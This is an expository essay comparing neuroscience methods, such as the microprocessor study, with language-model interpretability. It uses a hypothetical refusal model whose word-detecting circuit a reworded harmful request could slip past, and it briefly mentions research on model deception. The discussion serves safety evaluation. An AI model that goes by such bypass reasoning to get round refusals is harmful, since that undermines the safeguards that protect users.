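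Engineers explain the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers and storing the result in a register, which holds a single number. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead someone toward this description.

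They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors affected no game, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one.

The games are programs that the chip reads from memory, and none of its wiring is specific to one game. A researcher who saw the same result in a brain might still conclude that the 186 transistors were specialized for particular games. Suppose only *Donkey Kong* has to subtract before it draws its first frame. Breaking a transistor used in subtraction would then stop only *Donkey Kong*, although any other game that subtracts later would need the same transistor.

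Recordings were misleading too. The researchers treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but the five they illustrate have no direct role in setting it. The match probably reflects differences between stages of the game. They also averaged the activity of neighboring transistors, as some brain recordings do with neurons, and found brain-like rhythms. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation.

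Other methods found some real features of the chip. Granger causality, which tests whether past values of one signal help predict another, correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic. For *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method summarized the activity of all the transistors as six signals, some of which followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These signals do little to explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

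The wiring itself gave somewhat better clues. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), an earlier study by the same researchers, searched for patterns in the connections of one part of the chip. It recovered groups of transistors that a computer architect would recognize, including one that stores information and one that controls three of the registers. But only someone who already knows what a register is would recognize them, and the groups alone do not show how the chip runs a program.

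### Objections and replies

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some audience members said they had had the same idea years before, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports this reaction and quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Sejnowski argued that a chip's hardware is separate from its software, whereas learning physically changes a brain's connections. Brains also have backup circuits, and evolution has specialized them for tasks such as spotting an angry face.

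*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog post, develops this objection. Engineers keep the layers of a computer independent so that a programmer can write a game without thinking about transistors. There is therefore little reason to expect one transistor's activity to match anything in the game. Learning, by contrast, adjusts a brain gradually according to how well the whole animal does, which may tie the activity of single cells more closely to the outside world. Neuroscientists have found cells that respond to a particular person, and they have erased specific memories in animals. Training also adjusts artificial networks gradually, and researchers have found many features in these networks that they can interpret and manipulate with predictable effects. If this guess about learning is right, the chip is an unfairly hard test of the methods.

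Jonas and Kording think the chip should be easier to understand than a brain in most respects. It has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It is also deterministic, and experimenters can manipulate any part of it. Jonas and Kording agree that generalizing from chips to brains requires caution, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

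Other critics object to how the microprocessor study used its methods. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure does not mean a whole field would fail if it had decades to develop specialized tools and theories. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, points out that the study did not include stimulating small groups of components and recording the effects. An experimenter could use stimulation to learn how a transistor works, then a logic gate, then an adder. But this requires knowing which components form a module, and Benster notes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are.

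The analyses also began without a hypothesis about what the chip computes. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already described fictional neuroscientists who studied a computer with brain scans, electrodes and hammer blows and never learned how it worked, and concluded that experiments should test specific mechanisms. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. Disabling transistors would also have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, for instance by making it repeat a single operation.

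Even with these concessions, the experiment is a useful warning about false positives. The data were complete and noise-free, yet standard methods produced orderly results that suggested wrong explanations. Interpretability researchers can run similar checks on systems closer to those they study, such as the small transformers that Miller and colleagues compiled from known programs.

### Two explanations of a refusal

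A hypothetical case helps to compare views on whether an explanation has to be unique. A language model refuses to give instructions for making poisons and bombs, and its developer wants to claim that it will refuse harmful requests however people word them. Researchers find two circuits that each reproduce the model's refusals on every test prompt when run alone. They interpret one, the harm circuit, as estimating how much damage an answer could do, and the other, the word circuit, as detecting words such as "poison" and "bomb".

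Both interpretations fit because every harmful request in the test set contains a warning word and no harmless request does. They make different predictions about other requests:

| Request | In the test set? | Harm circuit predicts | Word circuit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I make a poison?" | Yes | Refusal | Refusal |
| "How do I make bread?" | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| A request for the same poison that avoids the word | No | Refusal | Answer |
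| "Which houseplants are poisonous to cats?" | No | Answer | Refusal |

The model could also use both circuits. It might refuse if either one is active, or one might override the other when they disagree. The test set cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the circuits never disagree on it.

### Explaining the training instead

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that a trained network may have no description short enough for a person to understand. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognize objects, but after training, its millions of weights store information about the world.

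Some tasks can be described briefly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for the board game Go, and any short list leaves out much that would improve play. Lillicrap and Kording think that much human knowledge resembles Go. For example, knowing about balloons involves knowing many facts that do not follow from a general principle, such as that they are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand the compressed networks either.

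Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying what produced the weights: the network's architecture, its objective (what training rewards) and its learning rule. People can describe these briefly and use them to build and modify other networks. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists should likewise concentrate on how brains develop and learn.

Researchers who followed this advice would explain the refusal by looking at how the developer trained the model. If training rewarded refusals only when the requests contained warning words, a model using the word circuit would have received as much reward as one using the harm circuit. The developer could add harmful requests without those words and harmless requests with them to the training data, then retrain the model. This might fix the problem even if nobody found out which circuit the old model relied on.

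The same training can produce different mechanisms, as it did in the fly vision models. Studying the training could therefore show that a word circuit is likely, but researchers would have to test or examine the finished model to find out whether it has one.

A single behavior may also have a short description even if the whole network does not. Lillicrap and Kording cited GPT-2 as a model that nobody understood well. Three years later, Wang and colleagues described how the smallest version of GPT-2 chooses between two names, although this is a tiny part of what the model does.

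### Artificial networks as the easier case

Circuit researchers are more optimistic, largely because of the advantages that Olah listed in 2021, such as access to every weight and the freedom to intervene anywhere. Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asked neuroscientists for help in a keynote at Cosyne 2026, a computational neuroscience conference. He asked the organizers not to post the talk on YouTube, but *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) describes it from an attendee's notes. According to this account, Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so researchers who cannot understand the models probably cannot understand brains either. He also told the audience that they had "two to three years" to influence the impact of AI.

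The talk was poorly received. The audience applauded an antagonistic question, and some people posted memes in the conference chat. The attendee agreed with the technical arguments but thought that Olah had misjudged the audience. Scientists who mainly want to understand intelligent systems have tended to move into AI, while many who stayed in neuroscience want to understand animals. Language models may be easier to study, but they may not be what these neuroscientists want to understand.

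Full access makes the refusal much easier to explain. Researchers can give the model the request that avoids the word "poison" and see whether it refuses. They can also disable the two circuits separately and then together to find out whether either one is enough for a refusal.

But full access does not guarantee a single answer, as Méloux and colleagues found even in tiny networks. In the refusal case, researchers can design an experiment to tell the two circuits apart because they already know about both. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the idea that one can work upward from a network's parts without prior theories. Researchers still have to choose which parts to examine, at what level of detail and under what conditions. In the refusal case, their choice of prompts made the two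 circuits look equally good.

### Prediction and control as the standard

On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict and control a system, so it can be incomplete and need not be unique. Lillicrap and Kording, for example, accept that an approximate model of how the brain computes eye movements could be useful for predicting them. In Brown's story, the neuroscientists compare 25 working computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, and learn to diagnose the fault from heat patterns without knowing how a computer works.

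Researchers can also control a model's behavior before they can fully explain it. In 2024, Anthropic briefly released a version of its model Claude in which researchers had turned up the activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. As *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* recounts, the model then brought every conversation back to the bridge.

A pragmatist would not consider the harm circuit and the word circuit equally good, because they make different predictions. The pragmatist would test both on new requests and keep the one that predicts better. If two explanations gave the same predictions about everything the developer cared about, the developer could use whichever was more convenient.

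However, good predictions can come from a shallow explanation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording* (2019), Kording acknowledged that simple models can account for 30% of the variation in activity in the brain's first visual area. But he added that one could account for half of the variation in a computer's transistors just by realizing that the computer is off at night.

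Predictions are also less reliable for inputs unlike those already tested. Suppose the developer takes a random sample of 1,000 harmful requests from users, and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would get a perfect score about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.003)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.05

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million harmful requests. The calculation also doesn't cover people who search for wording that gets around the refusal, because their requests are not a random sample. An explanation helps here by suggesting where to look for failures. Someone who suspects a word circuit would try requests without the usual words.

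### Combining several kinds of evidence

Pluralists think that no single method or level of description is enough. Both *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* and Vilas and colleagues build on Marr's levels and recommend using results at one level to narrow the possibilities at the others. For example, according to Vilas and colleagues, neuroscientists had long known where the brain's speech-processing circuits were, but they understood the role of each part better once they proposed the steps that the task requires.

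Vilas and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers found layers that carry factual information in a language model, but knowing where the facts were did not ensure that they could edit them effectively. The researchers may have misunderstood what those layers do.

Vilas and colleagues recommend guarding against such mistakes with severe tests, which an explanation would probably fail if it were wrong. The original refusal prompts were not a severe test of the harm circuit, because a model that only detected warning words would have passed too.

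*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* sets out a plan for studying deception that would also work for refusal. Researchers would first define the behavior and vary the harmfulness and wording of requests independently. They would then check whether the model's internal activity separates the requests by harmfulness or by wording, and trace the circuits responsible.

The paper also explains a test from brain research called double dissociation, which could show whether the two circuits have separate roles. Suppose the model refuses both the reworded request for a poison and the question about houseplants. If disabling the harm circuit stops only the first refusal, and disabling the word circuit stops only the second, the model probably uses both circuits, each for a different reason.

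Combining methods helps less if they share a weakness. If the behavioral tests, activity measurements and ablations all use prompts in which harm and warning words occur together, they could all support the wrong circuit. Pluralism also gives no rule for what to believe when the levels conflict. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* acknowledges that the algorithm is the hardest level to pin down, since behavior or neural activity alone rarely identifies it. Vilas and colleagues considered better curation of training data more urgent for safety than interpretability, whose benefits they called more speculative.

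### When several explanations are a problem

Having several explanations is harmless if every one that fits the evidence supports the claim someone wants to make. The harm circuit and the word circuit both predict that the model will refuse a harmful request that contains a warning word. If these are the only candidates, a developer can make that claim without choosing between them. But their predictions differ for harmful requests without a warning word, so the evidence does not support the broader claim that the model refuses harmful requests regardless of wording.

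This ambiguity may not matter for predicting a model's behavior, but it can be serious when a developer wants to change that behavior. Suppose two attention heads carry identical copies of the harm signal, and either is enough to cause a refusal. One explanation names the first head and another names the second. Both predict the same response to every request, so either can be used to predict what the model will refuse. But if the two heads instead supported a dangerous behavior that the developer wanted to remove, disabling only the head named in one explanation would leave the behavior intact.

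Showing that a model is unsafe does not require a unique explanation. If the model answers the reworded request for a poison, the developer's claim is false, whichever circuit was responsible. If it refuses, the word circuit cannot be the whole explanation. The harm circuit could explain the refusal, but the model might instead recognize harm only in English, or only in short conversations, and still pass every test so far.

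Nobody can check every possible explanation of a language model's behavior, so a developer can rarely show that only one fits. The developer can more realistically look for specific alternatives that would make the safety claim false, test for those, and limit the claim to the kinds of requests that the tests covered. For other requests, the developer needs protection that does not depend on the explanation being right, such as a separate filter that checks the model's answers for dangerous instructions. The filter could catch a failure regardless of which circuit caused it.
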